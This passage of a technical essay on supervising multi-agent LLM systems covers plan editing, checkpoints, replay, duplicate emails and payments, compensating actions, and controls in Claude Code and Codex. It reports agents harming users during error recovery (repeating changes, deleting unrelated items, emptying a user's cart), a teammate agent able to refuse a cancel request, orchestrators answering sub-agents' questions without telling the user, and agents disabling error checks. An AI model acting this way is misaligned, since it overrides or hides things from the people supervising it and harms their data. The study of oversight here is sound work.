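| D | Merge prices and delivery records | Merge prices and delivery records; mark missing prices |
| E | Write a report on prices and delivery | Write a report on prices |
| F | Email the report to the client | Email the report to the client |

The change to D follows from the consultant's instruction, but the change to E doesn't. The planner has dropped delivery from the report, and the consultant could easily miss that if shown only the new plan.

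Plover keeps every approved version of the plan in a branching diagram and labels each one with the reason for the change, such as a new instruction or a recovery from a stalled step. A consultant who returns after an hour could use these labels to see why the report no longer covers delivery.

Because completed steps can't be edited, if step A finished but missed three suppliers, the consultant has to add one step to find them and another to find their prices. The history stays accurate, but the plan becomes longer and harder to follow. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study asked to be able to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

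Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use. Plover fully completed 12 when it worked alone. The first author then supervised a second attempt at the other 26, of which 17 succeeded completely, 6 succeeded partly and 3 failed. Venkatesan and colleagues count the 23 full and partial successes as improved. The first author intervened about twice per task, usually for less than half a minute.

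These results show what an expert can achieve, and Venkatesan and colleagues call them an upper bound. The author knew the system well and may have recognised errors that an ordinary user would miss. The experiment also did not test a second attempt without help. Plover had already completed 12 tasks that were supposed to be failures, so outcomes may vary between attempts or set-ups, and some of the 23 tasks might have improved anyway. The researchers also did not compare Plover with stopping the agent and giving it a better instruction, so the benefit of the versioned plan itself is unknown.

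Two of the three tasks that the author couldn't rescue had started with a bad plan, and the later steps had built on it. Small corrections to the pending steps were not enough. This supports reviewing the plan before the run, although this is only two cases.

Even a careful reviewer may miss that a plan is wrong, because each step can look sensible. Venkatesan and colleagues had Plover write plans for tasks reconstructed from 25 recorded sequences of actions. On average, 97% of the planned steps were specific enough to execute, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the recordings. Some of the differences may have been other valid ways to do the tasks. The gap still suggests that supervisors should check whether anything is missing from a plan, as well as whether each step makes sense.

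### Does involvement in planning improve trust and results?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people. An assistant running on GPT-3.5 Turbo performed six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking flights. The experiment varied two kinds of involvement separately, which produced four conditions:

| | The assistant acts alone | The user checks each action |
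|---|---|---|
| **The assistant's plan stays as it is** | No involvement | Involvement in execution only |
| **The user can edit the plan** | Involvement in planning only | Involvement in both |

The plan editor let users add, delete, rewrite and split steps. Users who checked the actions could approve each one, give feedback or choose another action themselves. Three of the six original plans had faults.

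The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan and, separately, its execution. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or execution, or distrusted a faulty one. For example, if the consultant trusted a supplier plan that didn't mention tax, that trust would count as miscalibrated, even if the plan looked sensible.

User involvement improved results when people fixed a faulty plan or a wrong action. It did not help them calibrate their trust, in either planning or execution. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Involvement also increased mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks.

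That last result isn't surprising, because users who edited one of the three correct plans could only preserve its quality or reduce it. Some of the faults users could repair came from the assistant's design. It could take only one action per main step, so a plan that put two actions in one step counted as low quality. Many current agents can take several actions within a step, which removes that reason for editing. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also much weaker than today's models, so the size of any improvement in this study is a poor guide to what plan editing would achieve now.

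The finding about trust is more likely to hold, because it depends more on how people judge a plan than on how well the model performs. It agrees with the Magentic-UI studies of checking, in which people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A better planner may make the problem worse, since its remaining mistakes will be in plans that look right.

The consultant's approval of the whole supplier plan therefore gives little assurance that they have noticed what is missing. An editor could instead present the questions that only the consultant can answer, such as whether prices should include tax, how many units the client will order and whether agents may contact suppliers. Plover similarly summarises what the planner has inferred about the user's wishes, but Venkatesan and colleagues didn't test whether people notice when that summary is wrong or incomplete.

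## Resuming, rewinding and branching a run

Once the consultant rewrites step B and presses "Resume", the agents should continue from where they stopped, with the supplier list and delivery records intact. This is possible only if the program running them has saved enough of the run. The program may also repeat work it has already done, including sending an email.

### What the program has to save

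Developers call a saved copy of the agents' state a checkpoint. A complete one for the supplier run would cover the following:

| What to save | In the supplier run | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Web agent 2's instructions to the price agents, and their replies | The agents search for prices they already have. |
| Each agent's own state | The page open in price agent 2's browser | The agent starts again from an empty browser. |
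| Position in the plan | A and C complete, B half done | The orchestrator repeats or skips a step. |
| Pending calls | A form sent to supplier 8, with no answer yet | The agent submits the form again. |
| Files | The unfinished price list | Step D merges an old version. |
| Permissions | The consultant's ban on submitting forms | The agents go back to requesting quotes. |
| State of outside systems | Supplier 7 has received a quote request | Nobody remembers to withdraw it. |

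A program can record the state of outside systems but can't restore it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the changes the agent has made in the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse the changes only in part. If the consultant restores a checkpoint from 10:05, price agent 2 will have no record of its request to supplier 7, but the supplier will still have the request.

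OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers save a run while it waits for approval. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the SDK holds back any tool call that needs approval, pauses at the end of the turn, and returns the pending approvals with the state of the run. A developer can store that state in a database and load it days later. The state includes earlier approvals and any unfinished sub-agent runs. OpenAI doesn't list files or open web pages as part of the state, so the developer has to save those separately.

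This works at any depth of a hierarchy. If price agent 2 needs approval, the request appears on the orchestrator's run, so the consultant can answer it there without having to find the sub-agent. Every agent needs a unique name because the SDK uses names to match saved state to agents. The state also includes any data the developer has attached to the run, and OpenAI advises keeping passwords and other secrets out of it.

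### Snapshots and replay

LangGraph, which is developed by the company LangChain, resumes a run from a saved checkpoint. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each round of work, in which all the nodes that are ready run at once. In the supplier run, A would run in one round, B and C in the next, and D, E and F in one round each. Each checkpoint also lists the nodes due to run next, which an interface could show beside the "Resume" button.

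If C finishes and the program crashes while B is still running, LangGraph keeps C's result and reruns only B. But a person can rewind only to a full checkpoint, and there is none between B and C. A consultant who rewinds to the end of A to redo the prices will therefore also repeat the search for delivery records.

The developer also chooses how often LangGraph writes to storage. The safest setting writes each checkpoint before the next round starts. The fastest setting writes only when the run ends, fails or stops for a human, so a crash after an hour of uninterrupted work would lose all of that work.

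Temporal, a system for running long business processes, rebuilds the state from a recorded history instead. The developer separates the workflow code, which decides what happens next, from activities, which deal with the outside world. Calls to an LLM count as activities. Temporal records the result of every activity, and after a crash it resumes the supplier run as follows:

1. It starts the workflow code again from the first line.
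2. The code asks for the list of suppliers. The history already has one, so Temporal returns the same twelve names without opening a web page.
3. The code asks for the delivery records and the first prices, and Temporal returns those from the history too.
4. The code asks for a price that isn't in the history. From this point on, the agents do real work.

Replay works only if the workflow code makes the same decisions each time it runs on the same history. An LLM might well write a different plan if called again, but if the model call is inside an activity, Temporal returns the original plan. The code must also get the time and any random numbers from the record, since new values could change its decisions.

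### Which code runs again

| What happens | What runs again | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph receives an answer from a human | The whole node that asked, from its first line | Earlier nodes, and operations in this node that the developer saved as separate tasks |
| LangGraph receives an answer for a nested graph | The parent node that called the nested graph, and the nested node that asked | Nested nodes that had finished |
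| A person rewinds LangGraph to a checkpoint | Every later node, including model calls, outside requests and requests for approval | Nodes before the checkpoint |
| The OpenAI SDK receives an approval | Nothing before the pause; the approved call runs for the first time | The agents' earlier turns |
| Temporal recovers from a crash | The workflow code, and any activity without a recorded result | Activities with a recorded result |

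The second row comes from LangChain's *Durable execution*. The first row is the most likely to surprise people. Suppose one LangGraph node has an LLM write the covering email, asks the consultant to approve it and then sends it. When the consultant approves, the node restarts from its first line. The LLM writes a new email, the approval request returns the answer the consultant just gave, and the node sends the new email, which nobody has read.

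A developer can prevent this by writing the email in one node and asking for approval in the next. LangChain similarly advises putting side effects after the approval or in a separate node. An answer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls the restart intentional and describes it as "the contract". That is fair to developers, who can read the documentation, but a supervisor sees only an "Approve" button and can't tell how the node behind it works.

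### How one email becomes two

Step F can go wrong even if the developer has followed all this advice:

1. The email agent passes the approved report to the mail service, which sends it to the client.
2. The computer loses power before the program records that F has finished.
3. The program restarts and finds no result for F.
4. It runs F again, and the client receives a second email.

andrey described almost exactly this case on Temporal's user forum, in *Does Temporal Cluster guarantee atomicity of function execution?*, and a reply confirmed that the email would be sent again. Temporal cannot directly detect that an activity has been lost. It waits for a time limit to pass and then retries, as Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains.

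Recording the email before sending it risks the opposite error. If the power fails between the two steps, the record shows that the report was sent when it wasn't. *Idempotency and retries*, from the documentation for a similar system by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how developers can choose which of the two errors to risk. By default, a step that stops partway runs again. With the other option, the program confirms that it has recorded the start of a step before running it, and marks an unfinished step as interrupted instead of repeating it. The developer also has to turn off automatic retries, because a retry would run the step again.

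The second option suits a run with a human supervisor, who can check in seconds what the program can't determine from its own records. The interface could report that the email may have gone out, and the consultant could look in the "Sent" folder.

### Request keys, and when they fail

A unique request key, or idempotency key, lets the program retry safely. The program attaches a key such as "run 482, step F" to its request, and the mail service stores the key when it sends the email. If a second request has the same key, the service doesn't send the email again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* suggests building the key from the identifiers of the run and the activity, which stay the same when Temporal retries. AWS warns that a random key must be generated in a recorded step, because otherwise the program generates a new one during replay. If the service rejects the second request as a duplicate,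 the program should treat the rejection as a sign that the first request succeeded.

Keys work only if the service supports them, and a supplier's quote form probably has no field for one. Services can also delete keys. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, a tool stores a key for 24 hours by default, so a run that stops on Friday and retries on Monday gets no protection.

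Reusing a key can also be a mistake. Suppose the consultant finds an error in the report after the client has received it, rewinds to step E and corrects the error. If the new email reuses the old key, the mail service will treat the correction as a duplicate and discard it.

The worst choice is to let the LLM make up the key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested an agent that sent payments through a simulated bank, which recognised duplicates by their reference numbers. Each of the ten times the agent was restored to a checkpoint before the payment, it generated a new reference number and paid again. Ten runs without a restoration produced no duplicates. The result isn't surprising, since the restored agent had no record of the first payment, but it shows that the bank can't recognise a repeat payment if the model generates a new number for it. The researchers also surveyed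 twelve agent frameworks and found reports of problems such as repeated tool calls and resent emails for all of them. None guaranteed that a tool would run exactly once.

### How often recovery does harm

An agent can repeat changes it has already made even if the run never crashes. Many agents write short programs that make several changes. If the third change fails, the first two remain, and the agent sees an error message and tries again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, messages and payments. They found 1,897 failed blocks of code that had attempted at least one change before the failing line. In 70.6% of these, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same changes again.

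They then replayed a random sample of 200 such failures and compared the database before and after. They could confirm a partial change and judge what followed in 143 cases. In 30 of these, the recovery did harm, and the agents repaired none of it. Twenty recoveries repeated an action, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Adjusted for the mix of models in the collection, the rate of harmful recoveries was 24.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

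The rate was 29.5% for models from before 2025 and 14.6% for later ones. The drop may not be progress, because a single model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied most of the later cases and made different kinds of errors. Only 4 of its 11 harmful recoveries were repetitions, compared with 15 of 17 for the three main older models, so a monitor that looks for repeated calls would miss many of its errors. In the whole sample, a simple monitor of this kind found 75% of the duplicates and 41% of all harm. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, so the rates may not apply to emails or quote forms.

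Trofimov and Novikov also tried two kinds of key. In 17 replayed cases, gpt-oss-20b had to label each action with an identifier of its own. Six recoveries did harm without the identifiers, and five or seven did harm with them, depending on whether the program also blocked calls that bypassed the labelling. The model kept giving the same operation a new identifier. The pilot is small and used one prompt, but its results agree with those of the payment experiment.

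For the other kind, the program would build the key from the content of the call, such as the product and quantity. On the recorded runs, such a key would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, depending on which details it ignored. It would also have matched about 250 actions that the tasks required. For example, an agent that clears a shopping cart after a rejected order has to add the same product again. In the supplier run, a content key might catch a second identical request to supplier 7, but it would miss a first request that the agent should never have sent.

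Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent and having a second LLM compare each new call with it. If the call has the same purpose as a logged action, the agent would receive the recorded result. If the recipient or amount has changed, the call would wait until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They haven't yet tested this, and the second LLM could itself make mistakes.

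### What a correcting email can undo

When prevention fails, an agent or a person can take a compensating action, which counteracts the original action without erasing it. The idea comes from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a long process in which each step has a matching step that reverses its effects.

| Action | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
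| Overwrite the price table | Restore the earlier file | Nothing, unless another agent has read the new version |
| Request a quote | Withdraw the request | The supplier knows that someone is comparing prices. |
| Send the client a wrong price | Send a correction | The client has read the first price and may have acted on it. |
| Reveal the client's budget to a supplier | None | The supplier knows the budget. |

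A correcting email gives the client the right price, but it can't cancel an order the client has already placed, recall copies the client forwarded, or restore confidence in the report. It also becomes less useful with every minute of delay. If the only fault was a duplicate email, a correction would be a third message about the same report, and it might be better to do nothing.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that shows these limits before a user rewinds. A dialog previews which steps the program would restore or repeat and marks any effects the program can't reverse. For the consultant, it could show that rewinding to step B would restore the price list but leave supplier 7's request in place. That seems much better than an "Undo" button that works for only some steps.

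Someone also has to choose the compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has an LLM generate them when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a dedicated undo agent to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation* warns that an LLM may choose the wrong compensation. The AppWorld runs give this worry some support, because in three of them an agent recovering from an error emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. A developer could instead declare the reverse action for each tool. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has labels for read-only and destructive tools but none for the reverse action, its cost or its time limit.

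*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that compensation gets harder when agents work in parallel. If a supplier has replied to price agent 2 and web agent 3 has started using that reply, withdrawing the request affects both agents.

Another approach is to hold back side effects. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) lets a task take effect as a unit only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise reverses or compensates for the task's actions. *Cordon* (2026) collects external effects and releases them after checking the task as a whole. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions until no earlier conflicting work can arrive. They report cleaner recovery from artificial faults and very little delay, but the protection covers only actions that someone has correctly classified as irreversible.

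Holding back suits step F, because no other step needs the client's reply. It doesn't work for a quote request, because step B can't get the price until the supplier has received the form. Tools of this kind are also still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll anything back.

### Rewinding and forking in AGDebugger

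Most of these systems use rewinding to recover from failure. In AGDebugger, Epperson and colleagues' tool for releasing messages one at a time, developers can also rewind to test ideas. The tool saves a checkpoint of every agent before each message. Each agent needs two methods, save_state and load_state, and its developer decides what state to save. An agent that keeps nothing between messages is easy to save, but the web agent has to record at least the current page's URL and scroll position.

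When a user edits an old message, AGDebugger creates a fork, a second version of the run that starts from that checkpoint. The fork shares the earlier messages with the original, which stays available for comparison. A diagram shows each version as a column and marks where it branches off. According to LangChain, forks in LangGraph also leave the original history intact. But by default LangGraph treats a nested graph as one step, so if web agent 2 and its two price agents formed a nested graph, the consultant couldn't rewind to a point between the price agents' steps.

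Epperson and colleagues call their restoration of the browser "good enough". A web page can contain running programs, and part of its state is stored on the website's server, which AGDebugger can't access. The tool therefore reopens the page at roughly the same place and relies on the agent to inspect the page before continuing. In the supplier run, the agent might find an empty quantity box where it had entered 100 units. The tool can't undo a sent email at all, so an interface that offers forks should hold step F in every version until the consultant has chosen one.

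Fourteen people with LLM experience took part in the AGDebugger study. In the first part, six of them looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that couldn't rewind. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 minutes reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full one.

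In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen gave an agent more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to reset and edit messages at 4.9 out of 5, but only two got the right answer.

Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the work on a web page by having the agent sort a table first. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less influence because the model has already read many other messages. One participant resorted to capital letters to stop an agent from summarising a whole page. But an early edit also makes the agents redo more of the run, which gives them more chances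 to succeed for reasons unrelated to the edit, and two successes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Some edits failed because the web agent could handle only one task at a time and several participants had asked it to visit three sites in one instruction.

### Did the edit work?

An LLM can respond differently to the same messages, so a run that succeeds after an edit might have succeeded without it. Suppose price agent 2 finds the right price for supplier 9 in 20% of attempts, whatever its instructions. If the consultant tries five useless edits, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The consultant might then save that edit for next quarter's comparison.

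Epperson and colleagues chose tasks on which their agents consistently failed, so the two successes are less likely to be luck. But they didn't measure how often the agents would have succeeded if rewound to the same points without any edits. They recommend running an edit several times to see whether the result is reliable.

The best way to compare the two versions is to run each one repeatedly from the same checkpoint. Suppose the agent finds the right price in 4 of 10 runs without the edit and 8 of 10 with it. If the edit made no difference and the 12 successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a result at least this favourable to the edit would occur about 8% of the time. If the agent succeeded in 3 runs without the edit and 9 with it, the figure would be about 1%.

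Repeated runs would also show whether the edit had damaged something else, such as the format of the price list. But they cost ten times as much, and supplier 9's website could change between them. A developer who will use an instruction hundreds of times should probably run the test. A consultant who needs one price can check it on the supplier's page, since they don't need to know whether the edit caused it.

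### Resuming after the weekend

Suppose the run reaches the approval gate for step F on Friday afternoon, and the consultant opens it on Monday. The program can restore its own state exactly, but two suppliers may have changed their prices. The agents' messages still contain Friday's figures, with no sign that any are out of date. LangChain tells developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long wait, before acting on them. The program could recheck the twelve prices and highlight any changes before showing the consultant the report.

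If the consultant had approved the report on Friday, that approval should lapse once a price changes, because it applied to a different document. LangChain similarly advises companies that handle approvals in a separate system to require a new approval when a request changes, and to have the agent check the status in that system instead of treating "Resume" as consent. Akka, a software vendor, recommends that when a run pauses, the system save the list of people who may approve the action, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

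Saved permissions can also last too long. In OpenAI's SDK, a user can approve a tool for the rest of the run, and that approval remains in effect after the program saves and reloads the run. A consultant who allowed all quote forms on Friday may not remember on Monday that the permission still applies. Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back a one-time approval that an agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues found that a service can prevent such an approval from being reused by keeping its own record of used approvals.

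A developer may also update the agents while a run is paused, and the saved state may no longer work with them. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and keeping the old version of the SDK installed until those runs have finished.

The consultant's memory is harder to restore than the program's state. The closest evidence is how long AGDebugger's users spent reading logs. The logs of their two runs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. Each would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, so in 10 minutes the users can only have skimmed them. Those users were new to the runs, whereas the consultant would remember some of the run, perhaps wrongly. For instance, the consultant might recall banning quote forms but forget that supplier 7 had already received one.

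Akka also recommends saving the proposed action and the evidence behind it, which gives the consultant a starting point. For the supplier run, the screen could show the email and its recipient, the prices changed since Friday, the consultant's edits to step B, and the request supplier 7 has not yet answered. It should also show what the program will repeat if the consultant presses "Approve".

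## What current coding-agent products offer, and how developers use them

Software developers can already buy many of the controls that the purchasing consultant would need. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, GitHub and Cursor sell coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let one person start a group of sub-agents with a single request. Some of Claude Code's controls work well for one agent but have gaps once that agent delegates.

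### Four ways to run several agents in Claude Code

Anthropic distinguishes four arrangements by who coordinates the work:

- With ordinary sub-agents, the agent that the user talks to delegates tasks and collects the results in one conversation.
- In an agent team, which is experimental and off by default, a lead agent assigns tasks to sub-agents called teammates. Teammates can also message each other.
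- In a dynamic workflow, the model first writes a program, and the program then decides which sub-agent runs next.
- With separate background sessions, the user hands out independent tasks and follows them all on one screen, called agent view.

Dynamic workflows are for the largest jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advertises "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents" in one session. But according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, at most 16 subagents work at the same time by default, and a single run can't use more than 1,000.

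The table compares three of the arrangements as of autumn 2026. Details of the other two come from Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* and *Manage multiple agents with agent view*.

| Control | Agent team | Dynamic workflow | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of running agents | A panel in the lead agent's window | The phases of the run, then the agents in each phase | One row per session; sub-agents have no rows |
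| View into one agent | Its transcript | Its instructions, recent tool calls and result | Its latest output or question, or the full conversation |
| Message to one agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pause | None described; a key interrupts one agent's turn | A key pauses and resumes the whole run | Stopping a session keeps its conversation, and a reply restarts it |
| Cancel one agent | A key, or a request that the agent can refuse | A key; the agent's result is then missing | A key or a command |
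| Change to the plan | Ask the lead agent | Edit the program and run it again | Send the session a message |
| Rewind | Doesn't bring back teammates | Doesn't undo most sub-agents' edits | Undoes the session's own tracked edits |

A user can cancel a teammate by asking the lead agent to shut it down or by selecting the teammate and pressing the key. In the first case, the lead sends a request, which the teammate can reject with an explanation. That may protect half-finished work, but the key is the better choice when a supervisor wants to stop a side effect.

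In agent teams, a user can also have a teammate plan before it changes any files. The teammate then asks the lead agent to approve the plan, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code grants every such request immediately, without the lead agent examining the plan. "Plan approved" in the transcript therefore doesn't mean that anyone has read the plan, though the usual permission checks still apply to what the teammate does next.

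Questions from sub-agents are harder to support than messages to them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user a question from every sub-agent except forks, which copy the main agent's conversation and tools. If price agent 2 ran as an ordinary sub-agent and found prices in dollars, it would have to choose a conversion itself or return the question to the orchestrator. The orchestrator might then answer without telling the consultant.

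In Codex, control of a sub-agent depends more on the orchestrator. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a command for switching between the sub-agents' conversations and inspecting them, but to steer or stop a sub-agent, the user asks Codex to do it. The orchestrator might misread the request, which matters little if the user wants a change of wording but more if they want the sub-agent to stop.

Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks, so the user knows when a hierarchy exists. In Claude Code, once someone has turned on agent teams, a team can form during ordinary delegation without a request or confirmation. When Codex runs many sub-agents, it waits for all the requested results and returns one combined answer. The consultant would have to wait for the slowest price agent or open the other agents' conversations in the meantime.

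Claude Code also includes a research workflow similar to the supplier comparison. Its sub-agents search the web from several angles, check one another's sources and vote on each claim. Its report leaves out claims that fail this check. If a technical error prevents a check, the report lists the claim as unverified, which is better than counting it as false. But leaving out rejected claims can hide a useful disagreement. If one agent found a lower price for supplier 9 and the others wrongly rejected it, the consultant would have to look through the individual agents' results to find it.

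### From a request to merged code

Suppose a developer maintains the software behind the supplier comparison and wants to convert 40 files from JavaScript to TypeScript, a related language that lets a program catch certain errors before the code runs. With a dynamic workflow, the developer can act at the following points:

1. Before making the request, the developer can set permission rules, which also apply to the sub-agents. Allowing the necessary tools in advance avoids prompts during a long run.
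2. In the request, the developer can ask for a separate copy of the project for each file and a second agent to check each conversion.
3. Before the run, Claude Code can show the planned phases. The developer can accept or cancel the plan, add a comment, or open the program in an editor.
4. During the run, the developer can read any agent's instructions and recent actions, answer permission prompts, pause the run, and stop or restart an agent.
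5. If the approach is wrong, the developer can stop the run, edit the program and have Claude launch it again.
6. After the run, the developer can read the changed files, ask for corrections and have Claude open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the project's shared code.
7. The developer or a colleague reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

The prompt in step 3 doesn't always appear. In auto mode, where a classifier handles most approvals, Claude Code shows it only at the first launch, and any "Yes" counts as consent to later workflows. Someone who approved a small documentation task might therefore not see the plan for a large conversion months later. In manual mode, the prompt appears before every run unless the user has chosen not to see it again for that workflow.

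The list of phases is also only an outline of the full plan, which is a JavaScript program that a developer can read but the consultant probably can't. Magentic-UI avoids this problem by presenting its steps in plain language.

Once the run starts, nobody can send it new instructions. If the developer reads the first 10 converted files and sees that the agents have switched off error checks instead of fixing the errors, they can't tell the agents working on the other 30. Anthropic advises people who want to approve each stage to run each one as a separate workflow. The developer could then convert five files, read them, correct the instructions and start the remaining 35. Anthropic also recommends a small trial to estimate the cost.

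### What happens when the developer stops one agent

Stopping one agent can leave an unreported gap in the final answer. The workflow program receives an empty result for that agent, and Anthropic's sample program removes empty results before returning the rest. If one of 40 file conversions were stopped, a program written this way could return the other 39 without a warning. Comparing the number of input files with the number of results would catch this.

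The other drawback is that launching the workflow again can repeat finished work. Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses their saved results until it reaches one that failed. It then reruns that agent and every agent that started after it. An agent that the developer stopped counts as failed. If the developer stopped the agent on the fifth file and the others finished, a new launch would rerun 36 agents, 35 of which had already finished.

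Stopping the whole run can preserve more work because it doesn't count any agent as failed. Finished agents keep their results, and only the unfinished ones start over. But if the developer then changes the instructions for the fifth file, Claude Code again reruns that file's agent and all the later ones.

This simple rule repeats work in case a later agent used an earlier agent's output. In this example, the sixth file doesn't depend on the fifth, so a program that tracked dependencies in a task graph would rerun only the fifth file's conversion and any steps that used it. Until Claude Code can do that, it might be cheaper to let the run finish and correct the fifth file separately.

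Claude Code also automatically restarts an agent that produces no output for too long, giving it the same instructions, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of the previous one, but any files already changed stay changed. Repeating a conversion usually does little harm, but if a price agent stalled just after submitting a quote form, the new attempt might submit it again.

Claude Code prevents one kind of duplication. It won't relaunch a stopped run until that run's agents have exited, so two copies can't work at once.

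### What rewinding leaves in place

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user, who can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that this doesn't reverse:

- changes made by shell commands, such as deleting a file from the command line
- edits by most sub-agents
- most edits by the user outside Claude Code or by another session
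- changes to files that are links to other files.

The second exception matters most for a hierarchy. After 40 sub-agents have converted 40 files, rewinding would probably leave all 40 conversions in place. If the developer also restored the earlier conversation, the main agent would lose its record of the work and could mistake the converted files for the originals.

Anthropic recommends using Git for such edits. Git is a version control system that records changes to a project and can restore earlier versions. This is reasonable for developers, who already use it. But there may be no equivalent of Git for the consultant's price tables and documents, and Git couldn't withdraw a quote request.

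### Is a green label enough?

If the developer runs the session in the background, agent view shows the pull request's number beside the session. The number is yellow while checks or a review are pending or if checks fail, green when checks have passed and no review is blocking the pull request, and purple after it is merged. Anthropic tells users to review and merge when the number turns green.

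Green therefore means the change is ready for the developer's attention. In a project that doesn't require a review, the number can presumably turn green before anyone has read the code. A busy developer who sees ten green numbers might assume that all ten changes have been reviewed, much as some of Magentic-UI's users treated ticks as proof.

Agent view also helps a person divide their attention by putting sessions that need an answer near the top, showing the question and how long the session has been waiting, and letting the user reply without opening the conversation. A small model writes a one-line summary of each session. Sub-agents don't have their own rows, so a session with sixty price agents takes up as much space as a session with one, and its summary has to cover all sixty.

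### How 17 developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week for professional work, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. These developers should find supervision easier than most people do.

The developers described four forms of oversight, the first of which was control set in advance. Some spent a long time writing project instructions and listing things an agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Many felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because they relied more on ordinary prompts than on the standing instructions that experienced colleagues considered most important. In one case, another team had set up the agent, and the developer didn't know how it had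 chosen the model.

Joint planning took more effort. Developers drafted plans with the agent, split the work into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the central part of the code themselves to show what they wanted. One developer learned to do this after an agent left to work alone made a technical decision in one part of the project and a conflicting one hours later.

Developers found it hard to know how much to specify. One gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might write T into the program as a fixed stop, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. A person who knew the purpose might have inferred that. But developers who spell out everything may spend more time explaining the work than the agent saves.

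Developers rarely watched agents work, and most never read the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. Correcting an agent partway through a task often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This supports Claude Code's approach of editing a workflow and relaunching it, although newer models may respond better to corrections.

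Most oversight happened after the agent had finished. Developers were strict about code that had to fit into a large existing system. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. For prototypes, some gave agents full freedom and checked only whether the result worked.

Reviewing was slow partly because the developers hadn't written the code. One wanted to change a font size and spent a long time finding where to do it. Each correction could also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again. If a 400-line change needs three rounds of corrections, reading all of it once at the start and again after each round means reading 1,600 lines. If each round alters 20 lines and the interface reliably highlights them, the developer reads 460.

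### Four shortcuts

The same developers had found ways to avoid a full review. Dhanorkar and Passi describe four assumptions behind them:

| Assumption | How it saves time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its plan. | A plan is much shorter than the code. | The agent can skip a step or misunderstand it. |
| Code that passes its tests is correct. | A program runs the tests. | The tests may miss a requirement, and the agent may have written them. |
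| A quick look will reveal problems. | The developer reads only file names, summaries or a diagram. | A wrong choice can look as reasonable as a right one. |
| The agent can be trusted in an unfamiliar area. | The developer doesn't have to learn the area first. | The developer is least able to notice a mistake there. |

The last assumption seems the most dangerous. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but could judge only that the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although both could have relied on the same misleading source.

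Dhanorkar and Passi argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not signs of laziness. That is fair, because nobody can read everything that a fast agent produces. But the four aren't equally good, since tests provide evidence about the code itself and a plan shows only what the agent intended. The interviews can't show how many defects each shortcut let through, because the researchers recorded what developers said they did and didn't examine their code.

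The finding that developers rarely watch agents may already be out of date. Dhanorkar and Passi suggest that the interviewees didn't need to watch because they assigned small tasks, which agents finished quickly. That explanation may not apply to a developer who starts a workflow with hundreds of agents. The researchers call for studies of longer and more complex tasks.

### Porting Bun to Rust

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner published an account of a much larger task, porting Bun to the programming language Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The port involved 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 50 workflows.

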